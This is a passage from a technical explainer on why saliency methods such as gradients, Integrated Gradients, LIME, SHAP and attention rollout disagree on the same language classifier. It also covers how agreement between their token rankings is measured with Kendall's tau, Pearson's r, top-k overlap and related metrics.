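# Disagreement among saliency methods on the same model, and the diagnostic tests proposed in place of agreement

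## Saliency methods and the practice of checking one against another

A saliency method scores each part of a model's input by how much it mattered to one output. Many papers call this "feature attribution". In a language model the parts are tokens (words or pieces of words), and people usually see the scores as highlighted words in a sentence. Engineers use the scores to find out why a classifier went wrong, but different saliency methods often rank the same words differently.

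"Great movie for a great nap!" is a joke at a film's expense. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, a paper on a software library for comparing saliency methods, gave the sentence to a sentiment classifier, which missed the joke and put the probability of "positive" at 0.92. They then ran six methods on that single prediction. Three of the results:

| Token | SHAP | Gradient | LIME |
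|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| movie | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| a | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| great | 0.35 | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

SHAP ranks both instances of "great" highest and "nap" lowest. The gradient method and LIME both rank "nap" first, but LIME ranks the second "great" last, with a negative score, meaning it counted against "positive". The model's weights, the sentence and the class being explained are the same in every column.

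How an engineer should repair this classifier depends on which column is right. If the SHAP column is right, a cheerful word pushes the classifier toward a positive label regardless of context, and the repair is to add training text that uses "great" sarcastically. If the gradient column is right, the place to start is "nap".

When two saliency methods disagree, both explanations can still be convincing, which is part of the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, and most later work relies on this distinction. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. In their cautionary example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with highlighted reasons. If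 the highlights are plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons that the model never used.

A measurable benefit to users does not show that a method's explanations are accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, even though every highlight would be false, because the nicer-looking explanations would accompany the correct answers.

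### The methods and their formulas

A language model first turns each token $i$ into an embedding, a vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers. Here $x$ is the whole input of $n$ tokens, and $f(x)$ is the model's output for the class being explained, which may be a probability or a logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

The gradient method takes the derivative of the output with respect to the embedding:

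$$\nabla_{x_i} f(x)$$

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the token's embedding changes slightly. It describes the slope only at one point, so it can miss an input's effect where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient method gives no credit to the only input. This problem is usually called saturation.

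Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the embedding itself, as a dot product:

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

The idea comes from linear models, where people inspect each coefficient multiplied by the value of its feature. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that the product implicitly compares the input with an input of all zeros. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write that it can solve the saturation problem, but Shrikumar and colleagues write that it does not. It fails in the example above, where the product is two times zero.

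Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, makes the comparison explicit. The user picks a baseline input $b$ that stands for the absence of information, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from $b$ to $x$:

$$s_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

On the saturated example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the input gets a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, though their translation model needed 100 to 1,000, and they advise checking that the scores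 have the correct sum.

A black picture can represent the absence of an image, but it is less obvious how to represent the absence of a word. Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no word. They argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embedding vectors. Others use the embedding of a padding token (filler with no text), the embedding of a mask token, or the average of all embeddings.

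DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares the input with a reference, but it needs only one backward pass through the network. For each neuron it records how far the neuron's output and input have moved from their values on the reference input. Under its basic rule for nonlinear units, the ratio of the two becomes a multiplier:

$$m = \frac{\Delta\,\text{output}}{\Delta\,\text{input}}$$

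The method then combines the multipliers across layers much as the chain rule combines derivatives. An input's score is its multiplier times its difference from the reference, and the scores again sum to the total change in the output. On the saturated example, DeepLIFT also gives 1.

Occlusion, or leave-one-out, ignores the inside of the model. It removes a token, runs the model again and records the drop:

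$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Versions differ in how they remove a word and in what they measure. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erase the word and measure the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, which may not be the label the model predicted. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, replace the token with a zero. Every version fails when inputs are redundant. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output reaches its maximum as soon as either of two inputs is on. When both are on, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. A sentence that contains "great" twice may well be such a case.

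LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes many words at once, at random, and does so hundreds or thousands of times. It runs the model on every mutilated text and then fits a simple linear model to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2$$

Here $z$ is a copy of the text with some words removed, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which words remain, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as $z$ becomes less like the original. The fitted coefficient $w_i$ is the score of word $i$. LIME also limits the number of words in the explanation so that people can read it.

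Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Let $f(S)$ be the model's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ the set of all $n$ tokens. Then

$$s_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big)$$

The formula gives the average change in the output when token $i$ is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the tokens one at a time.

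Another example from Sundararajan and colleagues is the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zeros and the input $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$. Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. The first input added leaves the output at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so each gets one half. Integrated Gradients gives the whole 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path from the baseline. Leave-one-out gives 1 to each, since removing either sends the output to zero. All three answers are correctly computed and can be checked by hand, yet they differ, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the first two somewhat subjective.

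Computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating the model on every subset of features, and a tweet of twenty tokens has over a million subsets. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, a family of approximations in which an absent feature takes its expected value over the data. They proved that Shapley values are the only attributions that add up to the model's output, give nothing to absent features, and never fall when a feature's contribution grows. The proof assumes a definition of an absent feature, so two people who define absence differently can both compute Shapley values and get different attributions.

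KernelSHAP is the LIME regression with a different weight, which for a text that keeps $k$ of its $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

For the seven-token nap sentence, a text that keeps one token gets ten times the weight of a text that keeps three. LIME would give the one-token text less weight than the three-token text because it is further from the original.

Deep-SHAP adapts DeepLIFT for the same purpose. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes it as averaging DeepLIFT scores over many baselines. Grad-SHAP does much the same with Integrated Gradients, so each method shares most of its computation with the one it adapts.

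Attention weights are different in kind. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, computes in every layer how much each token's representation draws on the others, so these numbers come free with the prediction. The temptation to read them as importance scores is obvious. But the representations mix from layer to layer, and by the upper layers a position no longer stands for the token that it started from. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, found the weights in a six-layer model close to uniform above the third layer. Their remedy, attention rollout, averages the attention matrix $W_\ell$ of each layer over its parallel attention heads and multiplies the layers together:

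$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

The identity matrix $I$ accounts for the residual connection, which carries each token's own representation forward unchanged alongside the information added from other tokens. The scores are the row of $R$ for the special token that the classifier uses to make its prediction. The formula has no term for the class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates contributions to that token regardless of which class has the highest score, so it returns the same ranking for "positive" as for "negative".

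### From an embedding to one score per token

The gradient with respect to a token's embedding is a list of $d$ numbers, often several hundred, but a saliency map uses a single score for each token. Researchers have computed that score as the mean of the list, the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). The choice can change how the tokens rank. For example, a token whose gradient is $(3, -3)$ has a mean of zero and an L2 norm of about 4.2, so it can rank last by the mean and first by the L2 norm.

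Norms also discard the sign, so they measure how sensitive the output is to a token but not whether the token supported or opposed the prediction. The gradient column in the table therefore has no negative entries.

Atanasova and colleagues measured how much the choice between the L2 norm and the mean matters. They averaged each method's results on several diagnostic tests into a score from 0 to 1. On a transformer that judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, gradient times input scored 0.80 with the L2 norm and 0.36 with the mean. For the plain gradient, the choice hardly mattered (0.78 and 0.77). They suspect that averaging over so many values smooths out the differences.

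The version that performs poorly, the mean of the products, is the dot product divided by $d$, so it ranks tokens exactly as the standard formula for gradient times input does. A paper that reports good results for "gradient times input" may be describing the L2 version, which ranks tokens differently.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) counts the configurations that share a single method name. "Gradient" covers six, because there are three ways to reduce a token's gradient values to one score and a choice between logit and probability. Integrated Gradients covers eight when the baseline and the number of steps vary. The paper also shows a film-review sentence in which, for one fixed model, the token "eastwood" ranks highest by the L2 norm of the gradient, lowest by gradient times input and by LIME, and in the middle by Integrated Gradients. A developer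 who suspects that the model has learned to associate actors' names with good reviews could take that sentence as evidence either way.

### No answer key

Researchers can check a classifier's predictions against labels, but they have nothing comparable for its saliency maps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there is only one prediction but as many unknown scores as features, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit.

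Human labels do not show whether a saliency method is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who already understood how the model worked would not need the explanation. Annotators mark the words they think ought to matter, so matching their labels shows only that the method is plausible.

An odd-looking map is therefore hard to interpret. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, the method highlighted the name "charles" as a trigger for yes-or-no questions. They took this as an undesirable correlation the model had learned, and they may well be right. But a faulty method could have produced the same highlight, and they say they could not think of an empirical evaluation that would distinguish the two explanations.

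Without an answer key, researchers judged saliency methods against substitutes. Bastings and colleagues list human reasoning, gradients, the model's internal representations, changes in predicted probability and simpler stand-in models, and note that the resulting recommendations diverged. Other saliency methods were an especially convenient substitute, because comparing a new method with an old one requires no annotation, only a second set of scores and a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that is high when two rankings match.

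Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, named this practice "agreement as evaluation" and traced it to Jain and Wallace, who argued in 2019 that attention is not explanation because it correlated weakly with gradient and leave-one-out scores. Papers defending attention then used the same standard. Abnar and Zuidema supported rollout by showing that in the last layer of their six-layer model it correlated at 0.71 with leave-one-out scores, against 0.29 for raw attention. On a sentiment classifier they used gradients for the comparison instead, and the correlation rose only from 0.09 to 0.13, which is little support for rollout. It is also unclear what the 0.71 shows, because leave-one-out has the trouble with redundant words described above. Neely and colleagues ask whether any one method can serve as the standard for the rest.

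In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method makes its own assumptions about what importance means. Bastings and colleagues accept that different definitions will produce different scores, but argue that most methods still claim to be faithful and to identify the features most relevant to the prediction. For the engineer with the nap sentence, their argument is stronger. The classifier either relies on "great" or does not, and a definition of importance under which that question has no answer is of little use for repairing it.

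### One model or two

Disagreement here means a difference between the results of two methods applied to the same trained model and the same input. The same papers often also compare the results of one method applied to different models. Li and colleagues, for example, ran leave-one-out on three sentiment models. It ranked "masterpiece" as the most important word for the two models with gated memory, a design that helps a network retain information over a long sentence. For a plainer recurrent network, it ranked "pathetic" first and "masterpiece" tenth. A faithful method should give different results for these models, because they are different functions with different accuracies, so the difference in rankings is not evidence against leave-one-out.

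Two models that make the same predictions are a harder case. Jacovi and Goldberg report, without endorsing it, an assumption in part of the literature that such models must reason alike, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. Atanasova and colleagues reject this assumption because similar predictions can come from different reasoning. Their cross-model test, rationale consistency, measures whether models with similar internal activations also receive similar saliency scores. Sundararajan and colleagues require only that two networks receive identical scores if their outputs are identical on every possible input. This narrower requirement is easier to defend, but DeepLIFT can violate it.

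Retraining is the easiest way to confuse the two comparisons, because a second training run from another random seed produces a different model, even with the same code and data. Neely and colleagues trained three copies of each of their models and compared the methods within each copy before averaging. Someone with two conflicting maps and no record of how they were made should first confirm that both came from the same saved weights, explain the same class and start from the same kind of output (logit or probability).

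## How to measure agreement between two token rankings

Two saliency maps of the same prediction can look nearly identical or nearly opposite, depending on the formula that compares them. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, made up a seven-word example in which two methods explain a sentiment classifier:

| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
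| Method A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Method B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Both methods give "great" nearly all the weight, and they put the other six words in exactly opposite orders.

Kendall's tau is a count over pairs of words. If $C$ pairs stand in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then for $n$ words

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

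Seven words make 21 pairs. The two rankings order the six pairs that include "great" the same way and reverse the other 15, so tau is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43.

Spearman's rho depends on how far each word moves between the two rankings. With $d_i$ as the difference between the two ranks of word $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Between the two rankings, "The" and "is" each move five places, "old" and "Rashomon" each move three, "Japanese" and "movie" each move one, and "great" stays in place. The squared differences add up to 70, so rho is −0.25.

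Pearson's r uses the scores $a_i$ and $b_i$ themselves, measured from their means:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

This gives 0.99 because "great" lies far above the mean in both rows, and the other scores are so close together that their order barely affects the sum.

Top-k overlap is the fraction of the $k$ highest-scored words that the two methods share. For $k=3$, method A selects "great", "is" and "Rashomon", and method B selects "great", "The" and "old", so the overlap is one third.

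Jukić and colleagues consider 0.99 the right answer, because both methods separate the important word from the unimportant ones. But without "great", every score from B equals 0.07 minus the score from A, and tau, rho and r all become −1. The dependence of the 0.99 on one word may be fine for a reader who only wants to know which word mattered most, although the top-1 overlap (1 here) measures this more directly.

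### What a given tau means

Abdi (2007), in *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient*, interprets tau as the probability that a random pair of items is in the same order in both rankings minus the probability that it is not. Without ties, the two probabilities sum to 1, so the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$. A tau of −0.43 means 29% of pairs are in the same order, 0.2 means 60%, and 0.5 means 75%. *MCIR* (2026), which proposes a saliency method for features that depend on one another, reports the complement, $(1-\tau)/2$, as "disagreement", using a version of tau that corrects for ties.

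Two unrelated rankings have an expected tau of zero, but chance can take a single sentence some way from it. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* gives the variance as

$$\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}$$

For a sentence of 20 tokens, tau between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so it will usually fall between −0.32 and 0.32. For a 200-token review, the standard deviation is only 0.05. In a seven-word sentence, tau has to reach 0.62 to be significant at the 5% level, according to Abdi's table.

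Statistical significance depends heavily on the length of the text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with gradient scores using Kendall's tau. On film reviews averaging 179 tokens, the mean tau was 0.37, and the correlation was significant in at least 99% of reviews. On sentences averaging 19 tokens, the mean tau was slightly higher (0.40 and 0.38 for the two classes), but fewer than 60% of the correlations were significant. On news articles averaging 761 tokens, the correlation was nearly always significant, although the mean tau was 0.20, which means the two rankings ordered only 60% of token pairs the same way.

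Averaging over many sentences has a similar effect. Over 500 unrelated pairs of 20-token rankings, the mean tau has a standard deviation of about 0.007. A mean of 0.05 would be well above chance, even though the two rankings would put only 52.5% of token pairs in the same order on average.

Tau can also be low when two methods agree on the most important words. Suppose both methods rank the same three tokens first, in the same order, and order the other 17 tokens of a sentence at random. The 54 pairs that include a top token all match, and the remaining 136 split about evenly, so the expected tau is 54/190, or 0.28. For a 179-token review with perfect agreement on the top ten, the same calculation gives 0.11. Neely and colleagues report a film-review sentence where nearly every method highlights "technically", yet the average tau between methods is 0.01.

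Jain and Wallace concede that irrelevant tokens add noise to tau, but they doubt that noise explains their low figures, because it should have lowered every comparison and did not. Gradient and leave-one-out scores correlated with each other more strongly than attention did with either, by more than 0.2 on average. In a simpler model that does not mix information between words, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews was about 0.65. This is good evidence that something besides noise separated attention from the other scores, but it does not help someone with a single low tau tell whether the top words match.

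### Pearson or Kendall

Jukić and colleagues argue that researchers should replace Kendall's tau with Pearson's r because the size of a word's score matters more than its exact rank. Small changes in score can reorder the unimportant words or swap two top words whose scores are close. Tau counts each swap in full, however small the difference in scores.

They tested this with DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and the SHAP variant of each, on a recurrent network (a Bi-LSTM) and a small transformer (DistilBERT). The table gives their averages over the six pairs of methods. The last column shows their r values converted to the scale of tau, as explained below.

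| Model and data | tau | r | r converted to tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, subjectivity | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Bi-LSTM, short sentiment | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Bi-LSTM, question type | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Bi-LSTM, film reviews | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| DistilBERT, subjectivity | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| DistilBERT, short sentiment | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT, question type | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
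| DistilBERT, film reviews | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Pearson's r is higher than tau in every row, and Jukić and colleagues take this as a sign that tau had penalized trivial differences. But tau and r have different scales. Croux and Dehon warn in *Influence functions of the Spearman and Kendall correlation measures* that the two coefficients estimate different quantities. For normally distributed data, the expected tau is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$, so an r of 0.60 corresponds to a tau of 0.41 even without any distortion from trivial differences.

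The last column shows the average result of applying that formula to each pair of methods. The conversion accounts for the whole gap in the first two rows. In the others, tau is 0.02 to 0.10 lower than the converted figure, and the difference is largest for the Bi-LSTM on film reviews, which are long and full of unimportant words. The conversion is rough because saliency scores are not normally distributed. Still, it suggests that Jukić and colleagues are right about noise in the tail but that this noise causes the smaller part of the gap.

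A single outlier can greatly distort Pearson's r. Croux and Dehon simulated samples of 100 points with a true correlation of 0.8 and replaced one point with an extreme outlier. The typical error of r rose from about 0.04 to 0.37, while that of tau, converted to the same scale, rose from 0.04 to 0.05. Statisticians usually regard such a point as contamination, but in a saliency map it may be the most important word. A high r would then reflect the methods' agreement about that word. But r would be just as high if both methods gave one huge score to a full stop and disagreed about every word.

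Neely and colleagues, who used the same two kinds of model, mention in a footnote that Spearman and Pearson correlations gave results similar to Kendall's. The table is consistent with this, even though its coefficients differ in size. By either coefficient, the methods agree much less on DistilBERT than on the Bi-LSTM, and an r of 0.36 is still weak.

Another objection to r is that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 24 of them said this. LIME produces regression coefficients, for example, while SHAP values have to add up to the model's output.

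The objection applies only partly to r. Multiplying all of a method's scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change r, so the methods can use different units. But r does depend on how the scores are spaced. If one method spaces the scores of seven words evenly and another gives each word ten times the score of the word below it, the rankings are identical and r is 0.66. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compares ranks and top-ten lists but not exact scores, because LIME keeps only ten features by default and those features tend to get larger scores.

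### Signs, and the six measures of Krishna and colleagues

Anyone computing a rank correlation must also choose whether to rank tokens by signed score or by absolute size. For the gradient and LIME columns of the "great nap" sentence, tau is −0.14 with signed scores and 0.71 with absolute ones. The second "great" causes much of the difference, because its LIME score of −0.24 ranks last of the seven by signed score and first by absolute size. Absolute size is the fairer basis here, since the gradient column has no signs to compare. A published tau is hard to interpret if the paper does not state which ranking it used.

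Ranking tokens by the size of their scores can hide a serious conflict, though. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) give a pair of score lists with a Spearman correlation of 1.00 but a Pearson correlation of −0.83, because the scores match in size but not in sign. In another pair, the Pearson correlation is 1 to machine precision, but the ranks differ widely. For this reason, they include both coefficients in the objective when they train models to make saliency methods agree.

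Krishna and colleagues based their measures on what their interviewees said counts as disagreement. Of the 25 interviewees, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information, 19 looked at the signs of the top features, and 18 looked at their order. Sixteen checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. The table gives the six resulting measures for the gradient and LIME columns, using $k=3$ for the first four and all seven tokens for the last two. The "by chance" column gives the expected value for random rankings and random signs.

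| Measure | What it counts | Gradient and LIME | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | features in both top-k sets | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Rank agreement | the same, at the same position | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | features in both top-k sets with the same sign | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Signed rank agreement | the same, at the same position | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's rho over chosen features | 0.86 | 0.00 |
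| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of chosen features in the same order | 0.86 | 0.50 |

The first four measures are fractions of $k$, and feature agreement is the top-$k$ overlap defined above. Pairwise rank agreement equals $(1+\tau)/2$ when there are no ties.

The same pair of saliency maps can score 0 or 1 depending on the agreement measure. Both methods choose "nap", "movie" and "great" as their top three tokens, so feature agreement is 1. LIME ranks "great" first and the gradient method ranks it third, which puts the other two tokens one place lower in LIME's ranking. No token has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 0. The sign agreement of 0.33 isn't meaningful here, because it only reflects that LIME scored one of the three tokens as positive.

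Values on different measures are not comparable, because random rankings average $k/n$ on feature agreement, $1/n$ on rank agreement and one half on pairwise rank agreement. This affects a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, who set $k=5$ on a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants and found somewhat higher values for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other measures. Any two top-five lists drawn from seven features share at least three, so feature agreement could not have fallen below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71.

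### How many tokens count as the top

In the "Rashomon" example, the overlap for $k$ from 1 to 7 is 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25, 0.6, 0.83 and 1. The last value is 1 for any two rankings, since both top-seven sets contain the whole sentence.

*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) reports that earlier papers fixed $k$ at values such as 1, 2, 6 and 11. Krishna and colleagues chose 11 for news text, where it is a quarter of the average length. Any fixed $k$ covers a larger share of a short sentence than of a long one, so methods seem to agree more on short sentences. Length also affects how many tokens pass a fixed score threshold. Scores tend to shrink as sentences grow, so fewer tokens pass.

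A larger $k$ raises some measures of agreement, but not all. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) reports stronger agreement at larger $k$ for models that read database tables. In Krishna and colleagues' results on data about defendants, rank agreement fell as $k$ grew, because more features had to hold the same position in both rankings.

Jain and Wallace had considered comparing only the top $k$ tokens, but saw two problems: how to choose $k$, and how to correlate two lists that contain different tokens. The study of database columns solves the second problem by giving every feature outside the top $k$ the same average rank, $(n+k+1)/2$, and then adding up the differences in rank.

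Many papers report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared tokens by the number that appear in either top-k set. A top-k overlap of $o$ equals a Jaccard index of $o/(2-o)$, so the one-third overlap in the "Rashomon" example becomes 0.2 for the same maps. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) uses the index with $k=20$ and lists as an advantage that it needs no threshold once the top-k sets exist, although choosing $k$ already sets a threshold.

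Kamp and colleagues propose deriving $k$ separately from each map. Their rule selects a token if it scores higher than both neighbours and above the sentence's mean. They reason that neighbouring tokens often belong to one signal. In the gradient column of the nap sentence, the rule selects "movie" and "nap". It skips the second "great", which is above the mean but next to the higher-scoring "nap". The skipped word is half of the joke, and Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that isolated peaks may not match how people group words into phrases.

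The test of the rule used DistilBERT, six saliency methods and pairs of sentences averaging 21 tokens. The agreement score covers every token in at least one method's top set, and is the average share of methods that selected each token. With two methods, the score cannot fall below 0.5, because a token selected by only one method has a share of 0.5.

The dynamic rule raised agreement only modestly. Compared with a fixed $k$ of 1, it added 0.10 for gradient times input and 0.01 for Integrated Gradients. Compared with $k=4$, the average number of tokens that human annotators had highlighted, it added 0.02 and 0.01, and it added nothing over fixed values above 5. Some of the gain may come from selecting more tokens, since the rule selected 7.3 on average for Integrated Gradients and agreement for that method rises with $k$. The better argument for a dynamic $k$ is that it adapts to the length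 of each sentence.

Rank-biased overlap avoids a single cut-off. It takes the overlap $A_\ell$ of the top $\ell$ tokens at every depth and gives deeper levels less weight:

$$(1-p)\sum_{\ell} p^{\,\ell-1} A_\ell$$

*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) ranks training documents instead of tokens. It avoids Spearman's rho partly because the bottom ranks dominate that measure, and uses the overlap at a chosen depth instead. It describes rank-biased overlap as a refinement, though the user still has to choose that measure's parameter, $p$. On the "Rashomon" example, with the weights rescaled to sum to 1, rank-biased overlap is 0.73 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.64 at $p = 0.9$.

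### Matching the measure to the use

Most people who look at a saliency map see a few highlighted words, so the natural measure for them is top-k overlap, with $k$ set to the number of highlighted words and the chance level $k/n$ reported beside the score. Rank-biased overlap is a reasonable substitute when the order of those words matters or when there is no good reason to choose a particular $k$.

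Tau suits short inputs in which every feature could matter, such as a loan application with a dozen fields. On long text it mostly measures the order of filler words, so a low value is a reason to compare the top of the two lists before concluding that the methods conflict.

Pearson's r works best when the scores have the same meaning, as in two runs of the same method. Even then, it needs a second measure. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), which compares repeated SHAP runs, points out that two sets of scores can be numerically close and still have different top features.

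Sign agreement is the measure to use when the direction of a feature's effect matters. One of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees had seen two explanations that conflicted in this way: a bankruptcy counted towards denying a loan in one and against denial in the other. Rankings by absolute size would not reveal that conflict because they ignore sign.

Sometimes only one pair of tokens matters, and two methods can disagree on it even when their tau is high. The engineer with the nap sentence needs to know whether the classifier relied more on "great" or on "nap". The gradient method and LIME have a tau of 0.71, but by absolute size the gradient method ranks "nap" above both instances of "great", while LIME ranks the second "great" above "nap".

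## How much saliency methods agree on the same model

Measured agreement between saliency methods ranges from nearly perfect to no better than chance. The methods agree moderately on recurrent networks and hardly at all on the transformer DistilBERT. Most of these measurements come from text classifiers that are small and old by current standards.

### Attention, gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace trained Bi-LSTMs with an attention layer on texts ranging from tweets to hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words. A Bi-LSTM processes a text in both directions and gives each word a vector that also reflects the words around it. The attention layer assigns a weight to each vector, and the model predicts from the weighted sum.

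For each text, they compared the attention ranking of the words with a gradient ranking and a leave-one-out ranking. Their gradient score is the absolute value of gradient times input. They held the attention weights fixed while computing it, so it misses any effect a word has by changing those weights. Leave-one-out includes that effect, and its results were similar. They repeated the comparison on a simpler "averaging" model, which computes each word's vector from that word alone. The table gives the mean tau for some of their datasets.

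| Texts | Attention and gradients, Bi-LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, Bi-LSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts, hockey | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Tweets, no drug reaction | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Tweets, drug reaction | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Discharge summaries, no diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
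| Discharge summaries, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

The newsgroup classifier had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.94, but attention and gradients ranked only 54% to 57% of its word pairs in the same order.

The values in the last column are high partly because of how the averaging model is built. In that model, a word's attention weight multiplies only that word's vector, so the weight is also a factor in the word's gradient and the two scores are almost certain to correlate.

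Jain and Wallace report better agreement where a few words strongly indicate the class, as in tweets about drug reactions and summaries of diabetic patients. The leave-one-out figures for tweets fit this pattern (0.40 with a reaction, 0.29 without), but the diabetes figures show the opposite, so the pattern is not reliable.

In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace changed only the model's attention weights. One Bi-LSTM gave a scathing film review a score of 0.01, meaning strongly negative, with much of its attention on "waste". They found another set of weights that favoured "was" and produced the same score. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review typically moved the output by only 0.006. Across their datasets, they could often find very different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01 in classification or 0.05 in question answering.

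Changing the attention weights generally did not change the model's output, which is a problem for anyone who reads the highlight on "waste" as the reason for the prediction. The result is weaker evidence about how the model behaves in normal use, because the trained attention layer might never produce the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, and also that a prediction may have several valid explanations. The exception was the summaries that the model classed as diabetic, where changing the weights did change the output.

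### Five newer methods on two classifiers

The comparison with attention did not show whether other saliency methods agree better with each other. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP with each other and with attention. They used raw weights as the attention scores for a Bi-LSTM and rollout scores for DistilBERT.

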